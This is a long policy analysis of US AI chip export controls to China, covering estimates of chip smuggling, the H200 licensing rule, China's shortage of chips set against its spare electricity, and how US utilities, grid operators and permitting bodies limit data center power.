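The simplest way around the controls is diversion, in which a company in a permitted country buys chips and someone ships them on to China. Most known cases involve an obscure company that orders far more chips than its business needs. Megaspeed, nominally Singaporean, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it could find only about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had found substantially all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.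 A Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers. These would need more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and Grunewald points out that all of Thailand has only a few hundred. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also traced chips that reached China through university purchases.

Every estimate of the total number of smuggled chips depends on guesswork about how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) made two estimates. The first added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which had the combined compute of nearly 300,000 H100s, discounted them for false allegations, and scaled up the result on the assumption that about a quarter of diversion is detected. The second multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by what each might sell. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents,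 and combining the two methods gave 660,000 through the end of 2025. The range is very wide because the assumed detection rate could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

SemiAnalysis has published a higher figure for a later date. In November, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting models like the H20 that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. The December article by Nanos and colleagues repeats the figure and adds evidence from trade statistics. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. China classifies imports by where they were made, while Taiwan classifies exports by where it sent them, so the gap includes servers that passed through a third country. Many were ordinary servers that anyone may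 sell to China, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they were AI servers. Nanos and colleagues estimate the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

The 1.5 GW comes from SemiAnalysis's commercial model of where chips go, which only its subscribers can examine, but the public numbers allow a rough check:

1. Epoch AI's median estimate through 2025 is about 466,000 physical chips. With cooling and other overhead, the older ones need about 1.75 kilowatts each and the newer ones about 2.5, so together they would draw 0.8 to 1.2 GW.
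2. At $400,000 a server, $11 billion buys 27,500 servers. With eight chips in each, that is 220,000 chips, or another 0.55 GW in 2026.
3. The total is roughly 1.4 to 1.7 GW.

This is close to SemiAnalysis's figure, though the agreement is partly coincidence. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips at between 211,000 and 1.1 million, and some of the $11 billion surely paid for ordinary servers. But these statistics would miss much of what Nanos and colleagues believe is the largest flow, chips re-exported from the United States.

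| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, a Washington think tank | 2024 | 140,000 | About 100,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 660,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | Through late 2026 | About 600,000, if each needs 2.5 kilowatts | Not given |

The estimates aren't fully independent, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converted SemiAnalysis's 1.5 GW into as many as 1.5 million chips. That allows one kilowatt per chip and leaves nothing for cooling or networking, so 600,000 is a better conversion if the 1.5 GW is the power of whole data centers.

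Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smuggled chips were about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, but only about 3 percent of the world's. Smuggling has therefore helped Chinese labs a great deal without bringing them close to American ones. Smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would be unlikely to pay if they could get enough chips another way.

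Renting chips overseas added more compute, and it was mostly legal before November. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. If smuggled chips are a third of what is inside the country, rented ones would be roughly a fifth of everything Chinese companies use. That is a crude upper limit on what the new rule could take away, since the two estimates are several months apart. The actual loss would be smaller because the rule exempts recommender systems and some operators will get licences. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may also still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

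Ownership will probably cause the most trouble. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, yet Megaspeed was not formally a Chinese company. The November rule requires sellers to check for indirect ownership and control, but a seller who wants the sale has little reason to look hard. For this reason, some US lawmakers want chips to report their location.

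Companies can stockpile between the first rumor of an export control and the day it takes effect. Huawei was still building chips in 2026 with foreign HBM that Chinese companies had stockpiled before the December 2024 controls. The Bureau left less time for this in November, when it filed the rule on a Monday and put it into force that Thursday, with a 30-day allowance only for certain shipments already in transit.

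### How long before a control is felt

How long a company that is waiting for power can go without new chips depends on how quickly it can plug in its idle ones:

months until the control is felt = idle chips ÷ (power added each month − chips still arriving each month)

The company in the earlier example has chips for 1.2 GW and power for 1.0 GW. Suppose it normally receives 0.05 GW of chips a month and adds power at the same rate. If a government stops all deliveries, the company can keep growing at its normal rate for four months by using its 0.2 GW of idle chips. If half the deliveries continue, it can do so for eight months, and if three quarters continue, for sixteen. If the government instead stops TSMC from making the dies, chips already in production keep arriving for about four more months, so even a complete halt takes about eight months to slow the company's growth. By then the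 company is running 1.4 GW of chips, which it can keep using even though it can't add more.

The formula's count of chips still arriving should include smuggled chips. If these arrive as fast as the company adds power, the export control never constrains the company.

Amazon's case suggests that a chip control may slow a company after only a short delay, even if power is what limits the company today. Suppose that all the racks Amazon expected in August 2026, about $5 billion worth, were still in a warehouse, and that it could power new racks as fast as it expected them to arrive after that, about $3 billion worth a month. Its idle stock would then replace less than two months of deliveries. The stock would have to be many times larger to delay the control's effect for years, which could happen if a company's power supply stopped growing while its chips kept arriving.

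Chinese labs have few idle chips, so losing access to compute affects them almost immediately. When a cloud company in Malaysia cuts them off, they lose that compute the same day.

Export controls change who has compute more than how much of it exists. A server that can't go to a Chinese tenant in Johor can go to someone else, and probably will, since compute is sold out almost everywhere. The controls may even help American labs a little if their own providers are short of chips. A government that wanted to slow AI down everywhere would have to act higher up the supply chain, by limiting what TSMC and the memory makers produce or the machines they need to expand. So far the controls have tried to do this only to China.

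### The objection that governments control what they can count

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that governments favor compute because it can be counted, and that this leads them to mistake it for the source of danger. The objection has some force. A model that steers a drone or picks out targets in satellite images can be trained on far fewer chips than the November rule allows, and the Bureau's stated worries include conventional weapons. Better algorithms also let developers do more each year with 12,000,000 TPP. Governments can also easily move a threshold for commercial reasons. Chips need a licence from a TPP of 4,800, but since January, chips with more than four times that TPP can get case-by-case review for sale to China, including the H200, which was no less useful to a military than before.

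Defenders of export controls usually argue that the alternatives are worse, because no one has found a way to license data or algorithms that would stop a determined engineer from copying them. Controls on large clusters are also meant to limit who can train the most capable general models and run them for millions of users, which takes a great many chips, rather than to stop every military use of AI. Chinese companies have spent heavily and taken legal risks to get those chips, so they evidently think compute matters.

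I find the reply convincing for controls on shipments, and less so for controls on rental.

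## When American scaling waits for power and Chinese scaling waits for chips

Export controls on chips hurt a buyer most when it has spare electricity. Chinese labs do, while Amazon and probably Microsoft have had chips they lacked the electricity to run. An idle chip in an American warehouse could be running in a Chinese data center within weeks, so the buyer and the seller would both gain from a sale. Whether the United States should allow such sales depends on what each country is short of.

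### What China has and lacks

China generated about a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, compares this with China's output of AI chips, which it estimates at 1 to 4 percent of the American level in 2025 and 1 to 2 percent in 2026. American output presumably means chips that American companies design, since TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan.

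They conclude that China has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make, and a rough check supports them. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire tests a deliberately generous forecast in which Huawei makes 4 million AI chips in 2027. If each chip draws 2 kW, including cooling and networking, together they would need 8 GW, less than the 13.9 GW of data centers Amazon already runs.

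Other estimates of Chinese output are similar. IFP, a Washington think tank, expects the United States to produce 21 to 49 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if there are no exports or smuggling. The range is wide because Nvidia's newer chips look much faster when measured on 4-bit numbers than on 8-bit ones.

| Source | Comparison | China as a share of the American figure |
|---|---|---|
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | AI chip output | 1–4% in 2025, 1–2% in 2026 |
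| McGuire, median case | Compute made by Huawei and Nvidia | Under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027 |
| McGuire, generous case | Compute made by Huawei and Nvidia | 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| IFP | Compute made in 2026 | 2–5% |
| Epoch AI | Compute made by Huawei and Nvidia | Under 4% in 2026, or about 1% with Chinese HBM alone |

These forecasts probably all draw on the same few public clues about Chinese factories, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The rows for Huawei and Nvidia also leave out the smaller Chinese designers, as well as Google and Amazon. Still, China would be far behind even if any one row were off by a factor of two or three.

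China's share of installed compute is larger than its share of chip output. In May 2025 it had about 14 percent of the world's advanced AI clusters, and the United States had almost three quarters. Much of the compute China runs came from abroad, including H20s, smuggled chips, and, by McGuire's count, nearly 3 million Huawei dies that TSMC made illicitly in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips were a third of China's compute and 3 percent of the world's, which implies that China held about 9 percent of the total at the end of 2025. The 14 and 9 percent figures come from different data, but a decline would make sense if China's stock is growing more slowly than everyone else's.

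Some of the more recent news is better for China. McGuire, writing after the Trump administration's announcement in December 2025, expected no Huawei chip to beat Nvidia's H200 before the last quarter of 2027. Huawei now says its Ascend 960DT will be ready in the first quarter of that year, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. But we can't infer from an earlier launch date how many chips Huawei can make. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* are also optimistic, but a company can supply most of a market that is small because few chips reach it.

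### Using electricity to make up for weaker chips

A lab with weaker chips can split a model across more of them, using fast links to carry results between chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of its Ascend 910C chips this way, while Nvidia's comparable system has 72 chips. McGuire rates the best American chips at about five times the performance of Huawei's, so 72 of them would match about 360 of Huawei's, and the two systems are roughly equal on paper.

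Huawei's system needs much more electricity than Nvidia's to do the same work. If one Huawei chip draws 2 kilowatts with overhead and one Nvidia chip draws 3, the Huawei system draws 768 kilowatts, about 3.5 times the Nvidia system's 216. An American company with a fixed grid connection would lose more than two thirds of its compute by switching to Huawei's system. A Chinese company with spare power would only pay a larger electricity bill, which is a small part of the total cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put electricity at less than 5 percent of an American AI data center's revenue in their baseline. CSIS warns that controls can erode in this way, from "hard stops" into "cost taxes".

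But electricity can't replace the parts inside the chips. Every weak chip needs its own HBM, so using five chips to do the work of one takes several times as much HBM, the part China finds hardest to get. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could have had enough dies in 2025 for 750,000 of its 910C chips, which use two dies each, but enough HBM for only 200,000 to 300,000.

That shortage does not seem to have ended. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company makes HBM in volume yet, although Huawei now ships its own without naming who makes it. The supplier could be a Chinese factory that is improving quickly, which would undermine the forecasts in the table, or Huawei could be using up its stockpile of foreign memory, which would fit them. The Chinese memory maker CXMT began mass production of a new generation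 of ordinary memory in September, which is useful experience, but stacking memory into HBM is a separate and difficult step.

Controls on chipmaking equipment add a second limit. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC has been stuck at the 7-nanometer generation that Nvidia last used for its A100 in 2020. Chips from that generation do less work per watt, but China has enough power to make up for that. They also do less work per wafer, which is harder to make up for because producing more wafers takes more of the restricted machines. Huawei planned 2026 chips with lower processing performance than the 910C, which McGuire reads as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling. Even in the generous case, he expects Huawei to build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of its larger SuperPods by 2027, against almost 300,000 comparable Nvidia racks.

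### What a sale does to the lead

Because China can't make enough chips to use its spare electricity, foreign chips are very valuable to it. Suppose the United States has enough chips for 12 GW and enough power for 10 GW, while China has enough chips for 2 GW and enough power for 10 GW. Under the smallest-ceiling formula, the United States runs 10 GW and China runs 2 GW, a lead of 5 to 1.

The United States now sells China 1 GW of chips. It still has chips for 11 GW, more than it can power, so it loses no usable compute. China's usable compute rises from 2 GW to 3 GW, and the American lead falls to 3.3 to 1.

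If the United States starts with chips for only 9 GW, the same sale leaves it with 8 GW of usable compute, and its lead falls from 4.5:1 to 2.7:1.

| American shortage | US compute, before and after | Chinese compute, before and after | Lead, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 10 GW → 10 GW | 2 GW → 3 GW | 5 → 3.3 |
| Chips | 9 GW → 8 GW | 2 GW → 3 GW | 4.5 → 2.7 |

The seller's shortage sets the cost of a sale, and the buyer's shortage sets its effect:

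seller's loss = the part of the sale that exceeds the seller's spare chips

buyer's gain = the part of the sale that the buyer has spare power to run

In the first case, the United States could sell up to 2 GW of chips without losing any compute, but selling a third gigawatt would reduce its compute by 1 GW. If China's grid were full, its new chips would sit idle and the lead would not change. In the second case, the United States loses compute, but its lead still shrinks mostly because China gains compute. If the 1 GW of chips had been destroyed instead of going to China, the lead would have fallen only to 4 to 1.

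Officials care about different columns of the table. One who wants American companies to have as much compute as possible will see the first sale as revenue with no downside, while one who cares about the American lead will see that the sale cuts it by a third. Much of the argument over selling chips to China is between people with these two goals, and better data on American shortages would not settle it.

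The example measures chips in gigawatts, but some chips do more work per watt than others. Nvidia's B200 does about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the H200, based on their rated power and processing performance. A gigawatt of H200s would therefore add less to China's compute than a gigawatt of the newest chips, though more than a gigawatt of Huawei's.

### The H200 and its licensing condition

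The same difference helps explain why Nvidia had surplus H200s. Its sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Nvidia was left with about 700,000 unsold H200s while customers waited for 3.6 million of its newer Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200. A company short of power has good reason to wait, since filling a site with H200s would give it over a third less compute than filling it with B200s. Cloud customers still wanted the H200s already running, and the typical rent for one rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025.

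On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would let Nvidia and AMD sell H200-class chips to China in return for a 25 percent fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security followed with a rule in January 2026. The rule eases review only for exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan had to enter the United States first, where the government could collect a 25 percent tariff on them.

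The exporter has to promise not to delay American orders and certify that the sale will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to American users. An American laboratory also has to test samples from each batch. The supply condition is meant to allow the first kind of sale in the worked example and block the second. It protects the seller's compute, but only the cap and the performance limits restrain the buyer's gain.

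The rule gave no method for testing the supply condition, so IFP proposed one that treats existing stock and new production separately. For the unsold H200s, IFP found only weak public evidence that American customers would lose out. Chinese buyers were reportedly paying about $27,000 a chip, while American buyers saw online prices of $30,000 to $34,000, so some American buyers might have wanted the H200s at the Chinese price. Under a strict reading of the rule, one such buyer would be enough to block a sale, but only Nvidia and its customers know whether there was one.

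Making new H200s for China was much harder to defend. An H200 carries six stacks of HBM and a B200 carries eight of the same kind, so the memory for 100,000 H200s could go into about 75,000 B200s. Each B200 has about 2.25 times the processing performance of an H200, so each new H200 made for China takes about 1.7 times as much compute from the United States as it gives China (0.75 × 2.25). In the second case, if the United States lost 1.7 GW instead of 1 GW, its lead would fall to 2.4 to 1.

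IFP's ratio assumes that the supply of this memory is completely fixed, which was roughly true in 2026. It also counts every B200 that Nvidia didn't make as lost compute, although some would have gone to companies without the power to run them. TSMC's check on its customers' power supply suggests that most would have been used. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s for China by early March, when it reportedly moved the capacity to its next generation of chips for American customers. Huang said later that month that production would restart.

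It is hard to tell how strictly officials applied the condition. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Records that a House committee released in November show that companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China and that the Commerce Department approved 879,868 of them, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the think tank IAPS, had estimated that the 50 percent cap would allow about 890,000. The two numbers may be close by coincidence, but they suggest that the cap, rather than any test of American supply, determined how many chips the department approved. The cap depends on how many H200s American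 customers bought in the past, which is a poor measure of whether chips are scarce now.

### Beijing's limits on buying

Few of the approved chips have reached the mainland. In January, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). By July the United States had licensed more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, DigiTimes). In August, Chinese officials let in the first batches case by case. Each company's American licence covered up to about 100,000 chips, and most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

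That left almost nowhere to send the chips. The January rule kept refusal as the default for Chinese companies' sites in other countries, and the November rule on remote access tightened the limits on those sites. This may be why so many chips ended up in Hong Kong, which American export law treats as part of China. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were there in early November (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, which fits Grunewald's estimate of 40,000 on the mainland.

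The chips in Hong Kong would draw about 1 GW at 1.75 kilowatts each, which is the size of the sale in the example. IFP's figures imply that they are equivalent to more than two years of China's own chip output at the 2026 rate. Under McGuire's median forecast of a million Huawei chips, each at best 60 percent as good as an H100 in practice, they are equivalent to about one year of output.

By the end of October, sellers on mainland China's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export controls, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Buyers can't get the chips they want at any official price, so they are settling for huge numbers of a poor substitute. This is strong evidence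 that chips are the input limiting their scaling.

So the Chinese government is making its own labs' chip shortage worse. McGuire thought its earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to win better chips. That was plausible then, but Washington later offered the better H200s and Beijing still held most of them back. Its reported instructions to companies suggest another motive. Officials reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training models, and wanted companies to run their models on Chinese processors. Beijing would then get American chips for the work that Chinese chips do worst and keep the rest of the market for Huawei.

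Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending in October and had stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason for the halt. At $27,000 each, those sales come to about 89,000 chips, so most of the Hong Kong stock must either have been sold earlier or still belong to Nvidia.

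### Sell, hold or send to allies

Supporters of sales first point to the revenue. If companies had sold every approved chip at $27,000, they would have taken in about $24 billion, and a 25 percent charge would have brought the US government about $6 billion. Nvidia could spend its share on research and on orders that help TSMC expand.

They also argue that sales keep China dependent. Chinese engineers who build on Nvidia's chips use Nvidia's software, and switching to Huawei would take them time. Kessler said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

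The dependence argument is weaker than it sounds while Huawei can sell every chip it makes, because an H200 then adds to China's compute without taking a sale from Huawei. It would be stronger if Chinese chips were plentiful, because a cheap H200 might persuade a company not to switch to them. Beijing can also prevent dependence by rationing imports, and has done so. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) points out that Beijing's power to approve imports selectively gives it leverage of its own, and that the licence conditions are hard to audit once the chips are in China.

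Opponents of sales stress that they would shrink the American lead. IFP estimates that unrestricted H200 exports would cut the American lead in compute made in 2026 from at least 21:1 to between 6.7:1 and 1.2:1. McGuire calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more compute in a year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Both forecasts assume far larger sales than Beijing has allowed, so they describe what the policy permits rather than its effects so far. IFP's most extreme case also assumes enormous Chinese demand.

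The United States could instead keep the spare chips until it has power for them. Suppose that in the first case it gains 2 GW of power over the next year and no new chips. Without the sale, it would run 12 GW of chips to China's 2 GW, a lead of 6 to 1. With the sale, it would run 11 GW to China's 3 GW, a lead of 3.7 to 1. The sale doesn't reduce American compute at first, but a year later it reduces it by 1 GW. If new chips arrive as fast as new power, though, the spare chips stay unused, and the United States gains nothing by holding them as they age.

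Sending the chips to an ally with spare power avoids this problem. In the first case, 1 GW of chips in an allied country would raise the combined total to 11 GW and the lead to 5.5 to 1. But the ally needs working data centers as well as power plants. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data center takes about 22 months from approval to first chips in the United Arab Emirates, the fastest of the ten countries they studied, and 24 in the United States.

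Making new H200s for China is hard to justify on any of these grounds, because it uses memory that American customers are waiting for, and the United States loses more compute than China gains. Selling the unsold stock was a closer call. Few American companies wanted those chips at the going price, so selling them took little compute from the United States, and the real objection was how much they would help China. Offering them more cheaply to American and allied buyers first would have shown whether they were spare. Most of them now seem to be in Hong Kong, where Beijing can decide when to let them in.

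## Power as a lever: utilities, grid operators and permitting authorities

Amazon had racks sitting in warehouses because it lacked the electricity to run them. County boards, state environmental agencies, utilities, grid operators and the regulators above them decide when a data center gets electricity, though they have no say over chips. Legislatures gave them their powers, mostly decades before anyone trained a large AI model, to protect neighbors, air quality, electricity customers and the grid. But when a company has more chips than it can power, these bodies' decisions determine how much compute it can run.

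### The approvals a developer needs

| Approval | Who decides | Usual reasons for refusal or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | County or city board | Noise, water use, traffic, loss of farmland |
| Air permit | State or local environmental agency | Pollution from gas turbines and backup generators |
| Service agreement | Local utility | Too little capacity, or a customer who may not pay |
| Grid study | Regional grid operator and the owners of the power lines | Lines or substations that the new customer would overload |
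| Retail rates and terms | State utility commission | Costs that would fall on other customers |
| Transmission rules | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Unreasonable or discriminatory terms |

Developers usually need these approvals in roughly this order, though they apply for several at once when they can. In Indiana, Amazon built its data center for Anthropic while the state was still reviewing the air permit, and had nearly 500 MW running within 18 months.

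If the land isn't already zoned for a large industrial building, the county board has to vote on whether to allow one, normally after a public hearing. Local opponents have the most influence at this stage, because the board members are elected and often live nearby. The board can also attach conditions, such as noise limits or a minimum distance to the nearest house, but these generally have to concern the use of the land.

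The air permit matters most for sites that generate their own electricity. Under the federal Clean Air Act, a gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a major pollutant a year usually needs a full review before construction, and the permitting agency has up to a year to decide once the application is complete. Smaller plants go through a quicker state process, which gives developers a reason to design plants that stay below the threshold.

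Most American utilities have a monopoly in their area and in return must serve customers there on reasonable terms. That duty doesn't oblige a utility to deliver a gigawatt on the date the customer wants. The utility can make the customer wait for new lines and substations, and in North America large transformers alone now take more than two years on average to arrive. It can also ask for money up front. In 2025, Ohio's utility commission approved terms under which new data centers served by AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85 percent of the power they request, even if they use less. Requests then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that developers drop two thirds of data center requests when they have to pay, which means that much of any interconnection queue (the waiting list for a grid connection) is speculative.

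The grid operator then simulates how the new customer would affect power flows to work out which lines and substations need upgrades. These studies already take about nine months in some regions, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, and the volume of new requests is adding to the delay. New power plants wait in a separate queue, and those that entered service in 2024 had typically waited 30 months for approval and then taken another 35 months to start operating. A data center can therefore get its connection before anyone has built enough generation to supply it.

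State commissions set the rates customers pay and decide who pays for upgrades. Developers rarely apply to FERC, but it approves the published rules and prices of grid operators that move power between states, so it can change the terms for every data center in a region at once.

### What a year of delay costs

These bodies' leverage over a developer depends on how much money the developer loses by waiting. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100 MW American data center filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips. They project 12 years of rental income, subtract the cost of chips, construction, electricity, staff and taxes, and add the estimated value of the business at the end of that period. They then discount the result to present value at about 6 percent a year. They value the data center at roughly $10 billion, and each year of delay reduces that by about 5.5 percent.

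| Change | Loss of lifetime value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Doubling of electricity prices | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60 percent of it | $172 million |

Most of the $550 million comes from the discount rate. At 6 percent, $10 billion of value that arrives a year late is worth about $9.43 billion today, a loss of $570 million, which is close to the full model's result. So the estimate mainly describes a company that earns the same money later. The cost would be higher for a smaller cloud company that pays 12 percent for its capital, which would lose nearly 11 percent of the value instead of 5.5.

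A delay also costs a company more if it has already bought the chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so a delay leaves little money tied up in unused chips. Amazon's racks, however, arrived before the power did. At $35 billion per gigawatt, the chips for a 100 MW site cost about $3.5 billion. If they stay useful for four years, a year in a warehouse wastes up to $875 million of their value, more than the $550 million that the delay itself costs in the model. The $550 million also doesn't include what an AI developer might lose by falling behind its competitors.

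The revenue figures are the weakest part of the model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that each chip starts out renting for $10 an hour, that customers use 70 percent of the capacity, and that rents then fall as they have for earlier chips. If steady revenue were 5 percent higher, the data center would be worth 8.5 percent more, a gain larger than the loss from a year's delay. The model also counts money by calendar year, so one extra month of delay can appear to help the company by pushing the chip purchase into the next year. The ranking of the costs is therefore more reliable than any single figure.

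If the cost of delay grows in proportion to size, a 1 GW site loses about $5.5 billion for each year it is delayed, or $15 million a day. A company can therefore reasonably pay double for electricity if that gets the site running a year sooner. This gives a county board or a utility a strong bargaining position and explains why developers spend so much to avoid needing their approval.

### FERC and the grid operators

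The federal government has so far used its authority over the grid to speed up data centers. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to write a national rule for connecting customers of 20 MW or more. FERC had historically left such connections to the states, and it took a narrower step on June 18, 2026, when it ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their rules for large customers or propose better ones. FERC (2026) suggested counting as large any new commercial or industrial customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at a single site. The orders did not change any rules by themselves, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out, and they did not affect existing deals.

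FERC wants grid studies to take 60 to 90 days. It also wants large customers to guarantee payment for upgrades, so that households don't pay for a line to a data center that never opens. Customers who agree to cut their use when the grid is strained would get new kinds of service, some of it available before upgrades are finished. FERC described all this as delivering "speed-to-power". States would keep control over retail sales, where customers connect, and which power plants to build.

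The most important of the six operators is PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois. In its order, FERC noted that PJM expects to host as much as 70 percent of future American data centers, and PJM projects 30 GW of new demand by 2030. PJM has spent the past year trying to find out whether it may turn data centers away or cut off their power before other customers'.

In November 2025, PJM's independent market monitor, which watches its markets for abuse, filed a complaint asking FERC to declare that PJM may refuse large customers it cannot reliably serve. Consumer advocates in five states supported the request, arguing that without this power PJM's review is little more than a formality. Generating companies, utilities and data center firms opposed it. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, agreed that PJM had no good way to manage the growth but objected to "rationing" connections.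 FERC rejected the complaint on March 23, 2026 (RTO Insider, *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads*, 2026). FERC found that the monitor had not shown that PJM would break any law without the authority, but it did not decide whether PJM could ever refuse a customer.

PJM proposed to let data centers connect but cut their power first in a shortage unless they brought new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan on October 9 because it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). Whether data centers can be cut off in a shortage is now largely up to the states.

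PJM's efforts to add supply have also been slow. In June, FERC approved a fast track for up to ten power plants a year for two years, each of at least 250 MW and able to start within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*). Twenty plants of the minimum size would supply only 5 GW, a sixth of the new demand PJM expects. PJM also planned an auction for emergency supplies but postponed it in September after FERC approved only part of the plan.

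The grid operators filed their new proposals on November 16. PJM wants to study data centers and power plants together in a single one-year review, Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. That is four to six times as long as the study period FERC asked for, although PJM's review covers more. Other operators concentrated on flexible demand, customers who bring their own supply, and making costs public. FERC must now decide which proposals to accept.

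### Texas and the moratoria

Most of Texas has its own grid, which FERC largely doesn't regulate, so the state legislature could act alone. Senate Bill 6, which took effect in June 2025, applies to new customers of 75 MW or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for the first study, show that they control the site, and disclose any similar request they have made elsewhere in the state. Those that connect after 2025 also need equipment that allows the grid operator, ERCOT, to have them cut off during an emergency shortage. Texas created by statute a power similar to the one that FERC would not let PJM create in its own rules.

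By June 2026, legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma had proposed bills to block new data centers, and officials in many cities and counties had suggested similar measures. A local moratorium usually lasts some months while the county rewrites its zoning code, and a developer can build in another county instead. A statewide ban in Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centers in the country, would be much harder to avoid.

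Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have gone further by proposing a national moratorium on new AI data centers until Congress adopts safeguards. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it is unlikely to take effect, and that it would give up the benefits of AI and leave AI development to authoritarian countries. Unlike the local bans, the moratorium is partly meant to change how companies develop AI. A developer who satisfies local opponents on utility bills or noise can build without changing its models.

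### Memphis and Abilene

A developer can avoid waiting for the grid by generating its own power, as xAI did in Memphis. In 2024 it moved into an empty appliance factory, where the local utility could at first supply only a few megawatts. Upgrades raised this to about 50 MW. Another 150 MW required a new substation and approval from the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company that supplies the city, whose board agreed in November. By then xAI was already running its chips on gas turbines that it had brought to the site. In spring 2025, opponents represented by the Southern Environmental Law Center took aerial photographs of 35 turbines with a combined capacity of about 420 MW.

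That many turbines would normally need an air permit before they ran. But the county health department, which issues the permits in Memphis, treated them as temporary equipment, which needed no permit if it stayed for less than 364 days. The law center argued that turbines of this size needed permits from the start. The county issued a permit for 15 turbines, totaling 247 MW, in July 2025, when the data center had been running for most of a year. xAI also put turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its next site.

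The utility was a chokepoint, and xAI spent heavily to get past it. The air permit could also have stopped the company, because only the county health department could issue one, but under the county's reading of the temporary exemption, the permit came too late to matter. A stricter reading could have delayed xAI by many months.

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, received its first permit for on-site gas turbines within two weeks of applying, without needing an exemption. Texas has standard permits for generating units that meet set emission limits, which probably explains the speed. The first 147 MW was running 13 to 16 months after construction began, depending on how one counts, and by December 2025 the site had an estimated 100,000 GB200 chips. Permitting had little effect there because officials wanted the project.

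### Behind-the-meter power and the turbine makers

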